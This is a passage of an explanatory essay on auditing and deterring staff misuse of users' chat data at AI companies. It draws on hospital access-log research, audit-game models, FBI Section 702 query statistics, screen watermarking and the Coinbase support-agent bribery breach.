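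Auditors will probably recognise more misuse if they can see the surrounding entries. If a medical secretary opens a patient's file once, it looks like work, but 79 times does not. Haga's plan to sample whole files would show such a pattern immediately, but a 2 percent sample has only a 2 percent chance of including the victim's file, however often someone has opened it. The company can instead sample individual accesses, which makes repeated visits more likely to be picked, and then show the auditor every other time the same person opened the same user's chats.

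Auditors can also use a random sample to estimate how common misuse is, but the estimate is imprecise when misuse is rare. If 60 of the 600,000 accesses were improper, a sample of 12,000 would contain 1.2 of them on average, and there would be a 30 percent chance that it contained none. Even if the auditors never overlooked an improper access, finding none in the sample would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that there were no more than about 150 a year.

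### Comparison with peers

Auditors can also compare a person with colleagues who do the same job. The invented company's reviewers together request 60 account histories a day, an average of 375 per reviewer each year. A reviewer who requested 900 would stand out, but perhaps only because she handles threats of violence, where the history matters more. Auditors should therefore compare her with others in her queue.

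Counts alone can mislead. At Ring, the supervisor took the spying seriously because of whose recordings the man watched, not how many.

More elaborate methods look at which records staff have in common. Fabbri and LeFevre calculate how closely two hospital employees work together by taking every patient whose file both of them opened and adding up

1/n²,

where n is the number of employees who opened that patient's file. A file that two people opened therefore says much more about their relationship than a file that a hundred people opened. In their small example, employees 0, 1 and 2 opened patient A's file, 0 and 2 opened B's, 1 and 2 opened C's, and 2 and 3 opened D's.

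| Employees | Patients in common | Strength of the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | A | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 0 and 2 | A and B | 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36 |
| 1 and 2 | A and C | 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | D | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A clustering algorithm puts 0, 1 and 2 in one group. The direct link between 0 and 1 is the weakest in the table, but both have strong links to 2. On real hospital logs, the method found groups that clearly matched the cancer centre and psychiatric care. It put some medical students in the psychiatric group, presumably because they were training there that week.

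In 2011, You Chen and Bradley Malin used groups like these to look for suspects. Their community-based anomaly detection system infers communities of staff from the patients' files they open, then measures how far each employee departs from those communities. They tested it on real access logs from a large medical centre, to which they added simulated anomalous users, and it picked out those users better than several competing methods. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a related approach from 2014, in which Menon and colleagues used the behaviour of similar employees to predict which patients' files an employee would open. They did this with collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films.

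These methods should work poorly on reviewers at an AI company. If the software assigns each flagged chat to one reviewer, no two reviewers share a chat, and every link in the table is zero. The assignments are also random, so an unusual mix of chats shows only what the software assigned. The company can usefully compare reviewers only on their own choices, such as how often they skip a case or ask for more context.

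### Decoy chats

A decoy is an invented chat that the company plants among the real ones. No case leads to it, so nobody has a work reason to open it, and any access deserves an investigation. Only the auditors should have the list of decoys, and the decoys need to look real.

Suppose the invented company hides 1,000 decoys among its 10 million chats. An engineer who copies 50,000 chats at random has a 99.3 percent chance of taking at least one decoy. Someone who browses 20 random chats has only a 0.2 percent chance, and someone who opens only an ex-partner's chats would never open one. Decoys are therefore much better at revealing bulk copying than the snooping that users probably fear most. Decoys with celebrities' names might catch more curious staff, since a snooper would search for those names.

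The company can also put invented chats into the review queues. If the excerpt clearly contains enough to decide the case, a reviewer who still requests the account's history is asking to read more than the task requires. One such request means little, but a reviewer who makes one in 15 of 20 test cases either needs training or is curious. Unlike ordinary decoys, these tests can detect unnecessary requests by reviewers who stay within their assigned cases.

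### Looking for a recorded reason

In explanation-based auditing, software tries to explain every log entry from other records, and people examine what remains, rather than searching the whole log for suspicious entries. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr Dave would explain why he opened her file. Fabbri and LeFevre define an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the employee who opened the file. An appointment with a different doctor wouldn't explain Dr Dave's access unless another record connected the two doctors, such as one showing that they work in the same department.

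They tested the idea on a week of logs from the University of Michigan's health system, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the files of 124,000 patients. They started with four explanations: an appointment with the employee, a visit, a document the employee had written, and an earlier access by the same employee. Together these explained 90 percent of all accesses.

Most of that success came from the earlier accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at the first time an employee opened a patient's file, the other three explanations covered about 11 percent. Appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurses who work with that doctor, so they used the first six days of the log to identify groups of employees who worked together and tested these groups on the seventh day. This raised the total to over 94 percent. Records of laboratory tests, medication and X-rays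 also helped, because they identify specialists who never have appointments with the patient.

An access can have an explanation and still be improper. The Bravis secretary's first visit to the file would have counted as an explanation for the other 78. A nurse who snoops on a patient of a doctor in her group would also have an explanation, even if she had no part in the treatment.

The test for false explanations was also easy. Fabbri and LeFevre generated fake accesses by pairing random employees with random patients. Employees had opened patients' files in only about 0.03 percent of the possible pairs, so few random pairs looked plausible. With suitable groups, more than 90 percent of the accesses that the software explained were real. But snoopers choose colleagues, relatives and celebrities rather than random patients, and colleagues may well have records that link them to the snooper.

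Explaining 94 percent of accesses would still leave up to 270,000 a week unexplained, far too many for people to examine. Many of these would be innocent. Accesses by nurses who help other departments with drips were among the hardest to explain, because the data did not include why each nurse had treated a patient.

An AI company can ask for the explanation before anyone opens a chat, as the case rule does. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that hospitals often can't, because staff change departments too frequently and a wrong refusal could harm a patient. So at the AI company, explanation-based auditing is most useful for checking engineers' access. Software can check whether each chat an engineer opened under a grant belonged to a user affected by the bug. It shouldn't accept an earlier access as an explanation, because last month's bug report doesn't justify another look today.

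### Real and simulated misuse

Researchers seldom have a log in which someone has correctly marked all the misuse. Hospitals know only about the cases they caught, which are probably the more obvious ones, so many tests rely on invented data. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* reports that early studies lacked validated measures of success and enough context to interpret each access, and that they focused on single healthcare providers.

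*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* applies a newer technique, the variational autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data and so rebuilds unusual data poorly. According to its review of earlier work, researchers rarely test such methods on real audit logs. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* used simulated hospital logs, based partly on Norwegian security requirements. A detector can do well on simulated logs simply because the researchers made the invented misuse easy to tell from the invented normal work.

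Monitoring can find staff who misuse their access. A system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access to patients' files between January and July 2018, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*. None belonged to the patient's treatment team or had permission. That is about 63 employees a month at one institution, which suggests that snooping in hospitals is not rare. The count doesn't include anyone the system missed.

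### One real alarm a week

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose again that 60 of the invented company's 600,000 accesses are improper. A detector that catches 90 percent of improper accesses and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper ones would produce

60 × 0.90 = 54 true alarms and

599,940 × 0.01 = about 5,999 false alarms.

Only 54 of the 6,053 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are real. An auditor would see about 24 alarms every working day, but only about one a week would be real. After a few hundred false alarms, she may start closing them as automatically as managers approve old permissions.

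Whether the company can afford this depends on how long each alarm takes to check. At 20 minutes each, one auditor could check a day's 24 alarms in eight hours. At 16 hours each, the low end of Haga's estimate for a whole patient file, the company would need about 48 full-time auditors to watch 40 reviewers. A single chat should take much less time to check than a hospital file that many people have opened, so the time per alarm is probably closer to 20 minutes.

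Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few improper accesses. If the detector caught every improper access but still flagged 1 percent of proper ones, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent. If it still caught 90 percent of improper accesses but flagged only 0.1 percent of proper ones, the share would rise to about 8 percent. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 in 11,000 proper accesses.

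Another solution is to count alarms for each person. A reviewer who opens 15,000 chats a year will set off about 150 false alarms. If she also snoops fifty times, she will set off about 45 more. If false alarms occur independently, the yearly number will usually vary by only about 12 either way, so 195 is well outside the normal range. Some queues will produce more false alarms than others, and the company has to allow for that. Counting won't identify a reviewer who snoops only once, because one extra alarm is within the normal variation.

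### Why flagged chats are harder to audit

Hospital methods flag access when the reader has no connection to the patient, because it is unusual for a nurse to open the file of a stranger on another ward. A reviewer's job at an AI company is to open 60 strangers' chats a day, many of them about violence or sexual abuse, and the company wants the reviewer to have no connection to the users.

Suppose the software assigns a reviewer a chat in which she recognises her neighbour. She reads it, makes the right decision, and later tells her husband about it. The log shows an open case, a suitable reason code and a normal reading time. The entry would be identical if she had not told him, so no analysis of the log can detect the disclosure.

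Reading time is also a weak clue of misuse. A reviewer who has a chat open for twenty minutes may be fascinated by it, reading carefully, upset, or away from their desk.

An auditor can learn more from the reviewer's own choices, but small amounts of misuse still don't stand out in the totals. If ten of a reviewer's 375 history requests in a year came from curiosity, her total without them would have been 365, and nobody would notice the difference. The auditor would have to judge individual requests by finding out whether the excerpt had really left a question unanswered.

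Judging whether a reading was necessary usually requires reading the chat, so the audit exposes the user to one more person. If auditors read the text behind all 12,000 sampled entries, they would add 12,000 readings a year. They can avoid most of these by checking the case file first. Reviewers could be required to enter the question they need answered before opening a history, and to record afterwards whether the answer affected the decision. If the question was "Has this user threatened the same person before?" and the decision depended on the answer, the auditor would have little reason to open the chat. If auditors needed the text for only 1 entry in 20, the extra readings would fall from 12,000 to 600.

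## Does logging deter staff from looking?

An audit that catches few snoopers can still protect users if the thought of it stops staff from snooping. In the simplest account of deterrence, someone who weighs costs against benefits will leave a chat alone if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is what they would lose and G is what they would gain by looking. If auditors check 2 percent of accesses and recognise all the misuse they check, L has to be more than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times G.

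Suppose dismissal would cost a reviewer at the invented company $40,000. Her expected loss from one improper look is 2 percent of that, or $800. This is probably enough to outweigh idle curiosity about a celebrity, but not a newspaper's offer of $5,000. If the auditors recognise one in four improper looks, her expected loss falls to $200.

Deterrence can weaken once someone has started snooping. If the company draws its sample at the end of the year, a reviewer who has snooped fifty times already has a 64 percent chance of appearing in it. One more look adds only 0.7 percentage points, so L would have to be about 137 times G to stop her. Daily checks avoid this because each new look carries its own 2 percent risk.

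How much logging deters staff depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. A log that nobody knows about deters nobody, however carefully auditors read it, while a rumour of constant checks might work for a while even if nobody reads the log.

Someone who opens an ex-partner's chats after a bad day may not weigh the risks at all. In the formula, a 2 percent chance of losing $40,000 is equivalent to a 40 percent chance of losing $2,000, but someone acting on impulse would probably find the second harder to ignore. A reviewer who asks for the account's history in every case may also do so out of habit, no longer noticing that she is making a choice.

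The formula also leaves out fairness. Most people wouldn't read a stranger's secrets for fun even if nobody could find out, but reviewers who see a manager go unpunished for doing so may stop feeling bound by the rule.

### A game between auditor and insider

An auditor with a limited budget also has to decide which accesses to check. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this decision as a game, building on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment.

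In their model, an employer can audit one of several targets, such as accesses to different patients' records. It sets the probability p_i of auditing each target i, and a punishment x between 0 and 1. The insider knows these numbers but not which target the auditor will check, and picks the target that suits him best. His expected payoff from target i is

p_i × (A_i − x) + (1 − p_i) × U_i,

where A_i is what the target is worth to him if the auditor checks it and U_i is what it is worth otherwise. The employer loses more from a violation that outsiders discover than from one that its own auditor finds. It also pays a cost of a × x for having a harsh punishment, even if nobody misbehaves, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

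The employer commits to its policy first and the insider responds, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The employer can therefore publish the policy, and the audit, like a good encryption method, should work even when everyone knows the rules.

Suppose an auditor can check only one of two chats. Reading a celebrity's chat is worth 0.8 to an insider and reading a stranger's is worth 0.2, but either is worth 0 if the auditor catches him. He can also read neither, which is worth 0.

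| Chance of checking each chat | Punishment | Payoff from the celebrity's chat | Payoff from the stranger's chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2/3 (celebrity) and 1/3 (stranger) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With equal checks and a punishment of 0.4, the insider opens the celebrity's chat. The company can stop him by doubling the punishment or by moving some of its checks from the stranger to the celebrity. Moving the checks is better because it does half as much harm through fear as doubling the punishment. At a payoff of exactly 0, he has no reason to look, and a slightly harsher punishment would make looking a loss. No split of the checks works if the punishment is below 0.4.

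*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each able to check only some of the targets, and allows a different punishment for each target. In the example, checking both chats equally would then work with a punishment of 0.8 for the celebrity's chat and 0.2 for the stranger's.

The model fits an AI company's engineers better than its reviewers, because engineers can choose which chats to ask for and reviewers mostly can't. Blocki and colleagues also assume that a check always exposes a violation, which is unrealistic when the reviewer had a valid case. This is still a difficult problem in auditing research, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists "noisy or partial verification" among the extensions its model still needs.

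### A warning email at a hospital

Some evidence on actual behaviour comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a study by Jiang, Culbertson and Bai of the US medical centre whose monitoring system caught 444 employees snooping in 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning on the night of their first violation and sent the other 225 no warning. In the email, the centre told employees that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work reason, and that doing so violated privacy.

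Of the 219 warned employees, 4 (2 percent) snooped again, compared with 90 (40 percent) of the 225 who were not warned. Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, an average of 3.6 each, and in 313 of these the employee went back to the same patient.

The trial is evidence about repeat offences, not first ones, because it included only employees who had already looked. The system was monitoring both groups, and monitoring alone hadn't deterred any of these 444 people, but it may have deterred many of their colleagues.

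The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned employees stopped without having been punished, though they may have expected to be. The email probably worked because it showed them that someone had noticed, which until then had been only a vague possibility.

The article calls the trial nonrandomised but also says the centre selected the warned employees at random, and it doesn't explain how. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patients' records. The results include only repeat violations that the system caught, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead would count as a success. But the difference between 2 and 40 percent is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

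An AI company could easily send a similar email, but would find it harder to match the accuracy of the trial, in which the medical centre later confirmed that every violation was real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, each of the invented company's reviewers would get about three undeserved warnings a week and would soon ignore them. If the company instead asked a neutral question, such as "What did you need to find out from this history?", innocent reviewers would be less insulted and snoopers would still learn that someone had noticed.

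### What people say they would do

Researchers can run experiments on first offences without waiting for real misuse by asking people how they would behave. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013) used a factorial survey in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*. In this kind of survey, people respond to short scenarios whose details vary, so researchers can estimate how much each detail changes the answers.

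The experiment covered four features of a computer system:

- identifiability, meaning that users know the system can link their actions to them;
- awareness that the system logs what they do;
- awareness that someone audits the log; and
- electronic presence, a sense that other people are there too.

Vance and colleagues found that these features substantially reduced people's intentions to break access rules. In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) later turned similar ideas into screen designs and tested them with pictures of a records system containing sensitive information.

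In *Deterring Unauthorized Access by Insiders*, Vance defines accountability as the expectation of having to answer to someone for one's actions. In his model, the screen features make users feel more accountable, which reduces their intention to snoop. Unlike the deterrence formula, the model doesn't require punishment, which might help explain why the medical centre's email worked before the centre had disciplined anyone.

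A review tool could easily include all four features by showing the reviewer's name above each chat, a note that it records every access, the number of accesses auditors checked yesterday and a list of colleagues who are online. But the experiments measured intentions, and people may give answers that make them look honest. Survey respondents also don't face a real temptation, such as being able to open an ex-partner's chats.

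A company could test the features on real behaviour by showing them to half of its reviewers, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose the invented company's 60 improper accesses a year all came from reviewers, and the features halved the number among the 20 who saw them. Those reviewers would make 15 improper accesses a year and the others would make 30. A 2 percent sample would contain, on average, 0.3 of the 15 and 0.6 of the 30, so the company couldn't tell whether the features had worked. Unnecessary history requests in invented test cases are probably much more common, so the company would learn more by counting those.

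### The fall in FBI searches

The FBI has a longer record of how staff behaved as controls changed, though it concerns intercepted messages rather than AI chats. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without an individual court order. FBI staff can search the collection for a US person (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident) by name, phone number or email address, but only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence.

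The table combines figures from two reports. The 2025 count comes from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The other yearly counts and the changes come from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) by the Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog. Each year runs from December to November.

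| Year | Searches for US persons | Main changes at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches of searches; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Compulsory yearly training; special approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians and journalists |
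| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties; reasons required before the search; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval for nearly every US-person search, and an audit of each one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Previously unrecorded filter searches now recorded |

Deterrence may explain little of the fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data between 2021 and 2022. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems searched that data unless staff opted out, so many people searched it without meaning to. The FBI then reversed the default, and the court that supervises the programme saw no other apparent explanation for the sharp fall that followed. Batches of searches from one investigation into foreign hackers had also inflated the 2021 count, but the 2022 count was still 86 percent lower than the 2020 count.

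One decision can also produce thousands of searches. In one case, a single batch searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Requiring a lawyer's approval for such batches can therefore reduce the number of searches by thousands while changing only one person's decision.

The evidence on written reasons is more useful for an AI company. From 2019, FBI staff could choose a reason from a menu, but violations continued and the court questioned whether the menu worked. In autumn 2021, the FBI made staff explain each search in their own words before seeing the results. Among the searches that government lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks writing a reason probably helped by making people think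 first. It didn't try to measure the effect of each change, because the FBI had made so many changes within a few years.

Reviewers pick reason codes from a menu, so the codes may help sort a log but do little to make a reviewer stop and think. The invented company could use codes for ordinary flagged chats and require written questions only for account histories. Its reviewers would then write about 60 questions a day instead of 2,400.

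Some FBI staff avoided giving written reasons for their searches. Until September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a reason before the search, some opened the results without entering one. One employee labelled a search for a US person as a search for someone else to avoid giving a reason.

The fall in the error rate is mainly evidence that staff became more careful, not that fewer of them snooped. The lawyers reviewed roughly 9,089 US-person searches in the year from April 2024 and found that 127 broke a rule, including 68 that failed the legal standard. Of those 68, 37 were typing mistakes, and only 18 were searches that the employee lacked enough facts to justify.

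### Searches that nobody counted

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a US intelligence fact sheet, reports that the FBI's US-person searches fell 94 percent between 2022 and 2025, but the count is incomplete. In about August 2024, Justice Department lawyers discovered that staff could use a filter in the FBI's main system to pick out messages involving a particular person. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but the system hadn't recorded it as one, so staff hadn't needed approval or a written reason. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records.

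The lawyers thought most of these searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. They couldn't check, since there were no records. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that, as a result, the counts for 2024 and 2025, and possibly earlier years, are incomplete.

Staff would have had to make more than 51,000 additional uncounted searches for US persons in 2024 to cancel out the fall from 2023. This may be unlikely, but nobody has the data to rule it out. Other searches go uncounted because staff mislabel them. In samples totalling 11,165 searches that staff had labelled as not involving US persons, the lawyers found 66 that did.

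### When staff look too little

Some FBI employees and Justice Department lawyers worried that staff had stopped making searches they should have made, and could miss a serious threat. ODNI also lists "individual caution" among the reasons searches stayed below earlier levels. Witnesses blamed the paperwork, the fear of discipline and "audit fatigue", or weariness with auditors' repeated questions. None of the staff who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, but several had heard colleagues say they were. Nobody has properly analysed the causes.

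The fear seems out of proportion to the penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI judged more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedures and found negligence in six. Those six employees lost access to the data and had to complete further training. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Staff still talked about "FISA jail". They probably greatly overestimated the risk, which helps deter snoopers but does harm when it frightens people doing their jobs.

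Suppose the invented company's reviewers request 15,000 account histories a year, and fear of the auditors halves that number. If the system shows ten chats from each history, reviewers would open 75,000 fewer chats a year. But if one in ten of the histories they no longer request would have changed the decision, they would also make 750 more wrong decisions a year.

To find out whether logging deters reviewers from looking, the company could plant invented cases in which the excerpt misleads and only the chat history shows what happened. A reviewer who never asks for the history in these cases is careless, afraid or too cautious. Auditors who look only for unnecessary requests would find nothing wrong with that reviewer's work.

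Monitoring can also intrude on reviewers without doing much for users. A company can log access without recording reviewers' keystrokes or filming them working at home. Even an ordinary log can do harm if managers use it to set speed targets, because reviewers then have a reason to decide from the excerpt alone and to skip a break after reading something distressing. The company should tell reviewers what the log records and use it only to investigate misuse.

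Reviewers also need a chance to explain themselves before the company punishes them. The FBI gives its staff this chance, but witnesses complained that some employees waited months for a decision. A long wait can itself be a punishment, even for someone who only made a typing mistake.

### Figures from AI companies

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft documents described above contain no figures comparable to the hospital's or the FBI's. They don't give the number of chats staff opened in a year, the share of accesses that broke the rules, or how either changed after a new control.

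If an AI company published such figures, it would need to explain what it counts as an access. A total taken only from the review tool would leave out engineers who queried the database directly, just as the FBI's totals left out people who used the filter.

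## What do access logs miss?

Even a log that records every access doesn't show what a reviewer does with what she reads. If she opens an assigned chat at 14:03 and closes it at 14:07, the log entry is the same whether she forgets the chat, describes it to her sister, writes down a name or photographs the screen.

Memory is the only leak that technical controls can't block. If each of the invented company's 40 reviewers remembers one chat a day well enough to retell it, together they remember 40 × 250 = 10,000 chats over a year of 250 working days. The company can only limit how much reviewers see, by hiding names and showing excerpts before full chats.

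An exact copy of a chat is usually more dangerous than a reviewer's account of it. Someone who hears the account has only the reviewer's word for it, while a copy contains the user's own words, looks authentic and is easier to sell. For instance, real prompts from Project Lily reached reporters.

### Blocked copying and remote desktops

A review tool can disable copying, downloading and printing, and a company-managed computer can also block screenshots. These controls prevent quick digital copies, including careless ones, but they don't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

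Blocking copying stops reviewers from pasting a phrase into a translator or looking up a slang term. If the tool offers no replacement, a conscientious reviewer may type the phrase into her own phone, which creates the kind of copy the company wanted to prevent. So the company should build a translator and a dictionary into the tool before it blocks copying.

With a remote desktop, the review tool runs on the company's server. The reviewer's computer receives only a live image of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The chat files never reach her laptop, so a stolen laptop contains none of them. A camera can still capture the image, as can software on a computer that the company doesn't manage.

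Remote desktops can be slow, especially over a home connection. If each click takes two seconds longer and a chat needs ten clicks, a reviewer who handles 60 chats a day loses 20 minutes (60 × 10 × 2 = 1,200 seconds). A company with speed targets should allow for this delay.

### Marks that survive a photograph

A watermark can help investigators trace a photograph of the screen, though it can't prevent someone from taking one. A visible watermark might print the reviewer's number and the time faintly across the chat. Seeing it all day probably deters some reviewers, but it makes the text harder to read and is easy to crop or blur. The watermark should show a number instead of a name, because a leaked photograph could otherwise expose the reviewer to the public as well.

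A hidden watermark encodes the number in small changes to the picture that are meant to go unnoticed. In newer systems, one neural network hides the number and another learns to read it back after software has distorted the picture as a camera would. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) describes several such systems. One, PIMoG, simulates tilted angles, uneven light, random noise and moiré (the ripples that appear in photographs of screens). Another, FPSMark, spreads the mark over several regions to handle photographs that show only part of the screen.

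*Sim-to-Real* (2025) tested four methods by photographing a screen from five distances between 20 and 40 centimetres. It measured the bit error rate, the share of hidden ones and zeros that the software read wrongly.

| Method | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StegaStamp | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| PIMoG | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| SSDS | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| S2R (the paper's own method) | 1.1% | 2.5% |

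These rates are low, but one wrong bit can point to the wrong person. The invented company needs 20 bits to number a year's 600,000 accesses. At an error rate of 4.7 percent, and if errors are independent, all 20 bits would be correct in only

0.953²⁰ = 0.38, or 38 percent,

of photographs. Hiding each bit five times and taking the majority would raise this to about 98 percent, but the picture would then have to carry 100 bits.

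More than half of all 20-bit numbers would match a real access, so a misread number would often lead investigators to an innocent reviewer. They should therefore check that the log entry is for the chat in the photograph.

The test conditions were also favourable. The camera always faced the screen squarely, and the researchers used the same screen and camera at every distance. The methods were designed for images, and a chat is mostly plain text on a flat background, where small changes are probably harder to hide.

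Stronger marks survive photography better but damage the picture more. *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by leaving the picture unaltered and creating a separate key to verify it, and reports better results than leading alternatives. The method is useful for proving where a picture came from, but less useful for finding a leaker. Two reviewers who open the same chat see the same unaltered picture, so a photograph of it can't show whose screen it came from.

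Watermarks are also limited when several people combine photographs of different screens. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* says existing methods mostly overlook this risk. Watermarks can't trace someone who types out the text or retells it.

At the invented company, only one reviewer normally gets each flagged chat, so a readable photograph of a chat may identify the reviewer without a watermark. But the user, or a friend the user showed the chat to, could also have taken the photograph. A hidden mark is most useful here because it can show that the photograph came from a reviewer's screen, which also protects reviewers from false accusations.

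### Rooms without phones

A supervised room prevents most photographs. Reviewers leave phones and other cameras in a locker, and a supervisor watches for any they bring in. Reviewers can still remember what they read, and the room works only if the supervisor is honest.

This protection takes some of reviewers' time and freedom, because they have to commute and a child's school can't reach them directly. The company should at least provide a staffed emergency number and let reviewers get their phones during breaks, especially since many spend the day reading about violence.

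Reviewers who work from home are harder to supervise. An employer could use a webcam to check for phones, but it would show only part of the room and might film the reviewer's family. It would also create a store of recordings from inside people's homes, the kind of data Ring failed to protect.

A compromise is to use the room only for the most sensitive work. At 20 minutes each, the invented company's 60 daily account histories would take 20 hours, or two and a half shifts. Three reviewers could handle them in the room while the other 37 read excerpts and single chats at home.

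### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to steal customers' data. The agents already had access to Coinbase's systems for their jobs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025), the criminals obtained

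- names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses;
- the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and partly hidden bank account numbers;
- images of government identity documents; and
- some internal company data.

They could use the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency, even though they did not get passwords, private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency) or direct access to funds. Coinbase said more than 69,000 customers were affected.

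The criminals demanded $20 million. Fortune (2025) reported on 16 May that Coinbase refused to pay and estimated that fixing the problems and reimbursing customers would cost $180 million to $400 million. Coinbase instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

At least part of the theft came to light because someone saw it happening. Five former employees of TaskUs, a US firm that provided support agents to Coinbase, told Reuters that a worker in Indore, India, was caught photographing her work computer with her personal phone (Claims Journal, 2025). A person familiar with the matter said this happened in January 2025, and several sources said Coinbase learned of it immediately.

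Most of the detail about the photographs comes from an amended complaint that customers' lawyers filed against TaskUs in September 2025. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers on*, her phone, sets out their allegations, which no court has reported as proven:

- The worker began stealing data in September 2024, about three months before the date Coinbase had given for the breach.
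- She and others received $200 for each picture.
- She sometimes photographed as many as 200 customer accounts a day.
- Her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.
- She and an accomplice recruited other employees, and some team leaders and managers took part.

If the figures are right, her phone held data on about one in seven of the affected customers, and 200 photographs would have earned her $40,000 in a day. The invented company's reviewer would lose the same amount if dismissed. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 May that low wages had made overseas agents susceptible to bribes. Low pay reduces L in the deterrence formula, because a badly paid worker has less to lose.

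TaskUs said the allegations were "entirely without merit" and that it had found only two employees who stole data, fired them and reported the matter to Coinbase at once. It also alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees were involved. The lawyers, citing a former TaskUs employee, said TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore because it couldn't tell who had taken part. A log of who opened each account would not have shown this, because an employee who helped a customer and also took a photograph would leave the same record as one who only helped.

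Coinbase's monitoring found some of the misuse. The company said in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had detected staff opening data "without business need" in previous months, but it connected these incidents to a wider campaign only after the ransom demand arrived on 11 May. A case rule might have blocked those openings, but it would not have stopped agents from photographing the data of customers who had asked for help. Masking limited the damage in both situations because agents couldn't photograph digits that the screen didn't show.

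Coinbase ended its relationship with TaskUs. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former customer service agent in India (Bloomberg Government, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Blockworks reports that most customers' cases against Coinbase itself have gone to arbitration. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims in a suit against TaskUs (Perera, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*, 2026).

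### Copies outside the review tool

All the leaks described so far begin with a logged access. Staff can also read chat text without creating a log entry if the text exists outside the store that the log covers.

| Copy | Why the company has it | What the chat store's log shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | To recover from a failure | The nightly copying, at most |
| Debugging record | To find out why the software failed | Nothing |
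| Research dataset | To study misuse or train a classifier | The original export |
| Contractor's system | To have an outside firm rate or label chats | The transfer to the firm |

Debugging records are easy to overlook because nobody sets out to store chats in them. Suppose the invented company's 10 million chats contain ten messages each, and the software saves the full text whenever a reply fails, which happens once in 1,000 messages. The records would then hold 100,000 messages. If these came from different chats and all 160 engineers could open the records, there would be

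160 × 100,000 = 16,000,000

reader-chat pairs, each with access to part of a chat. The review queues, after all the work of assigning cases, have 2,400 a day.

Access logs don't record who reads chats once the chats are in a research dataset. If a researcher exports 50,000 flagged chats and five colleagues each read 200 of them, the log shows the export but none of the 1,000 readings. Removing usernames makes the dataset safer, but it can prevent the company from finding a user's chats when the user asks to have them deleted. The company can avoid this by keeping in the dataset the random ID that the access log uses for each chat.

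An outside firm may keep a good log, but the company has to be able to read it. The contract should require the firm to send its log entries daily in the same format, with a separate identifier for each contractor. Otherwise the company could spend weeks asking for records after a complaint, and the firm would be investigating itself.

### AI agents that read chats for staff

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files and running code. Suppose an engineer asks one to find out why the chatbot answers Polish users in Czech. The agent opens 3,000 chats in a few minutes and gives her a half-page summary that quotes 12 users.

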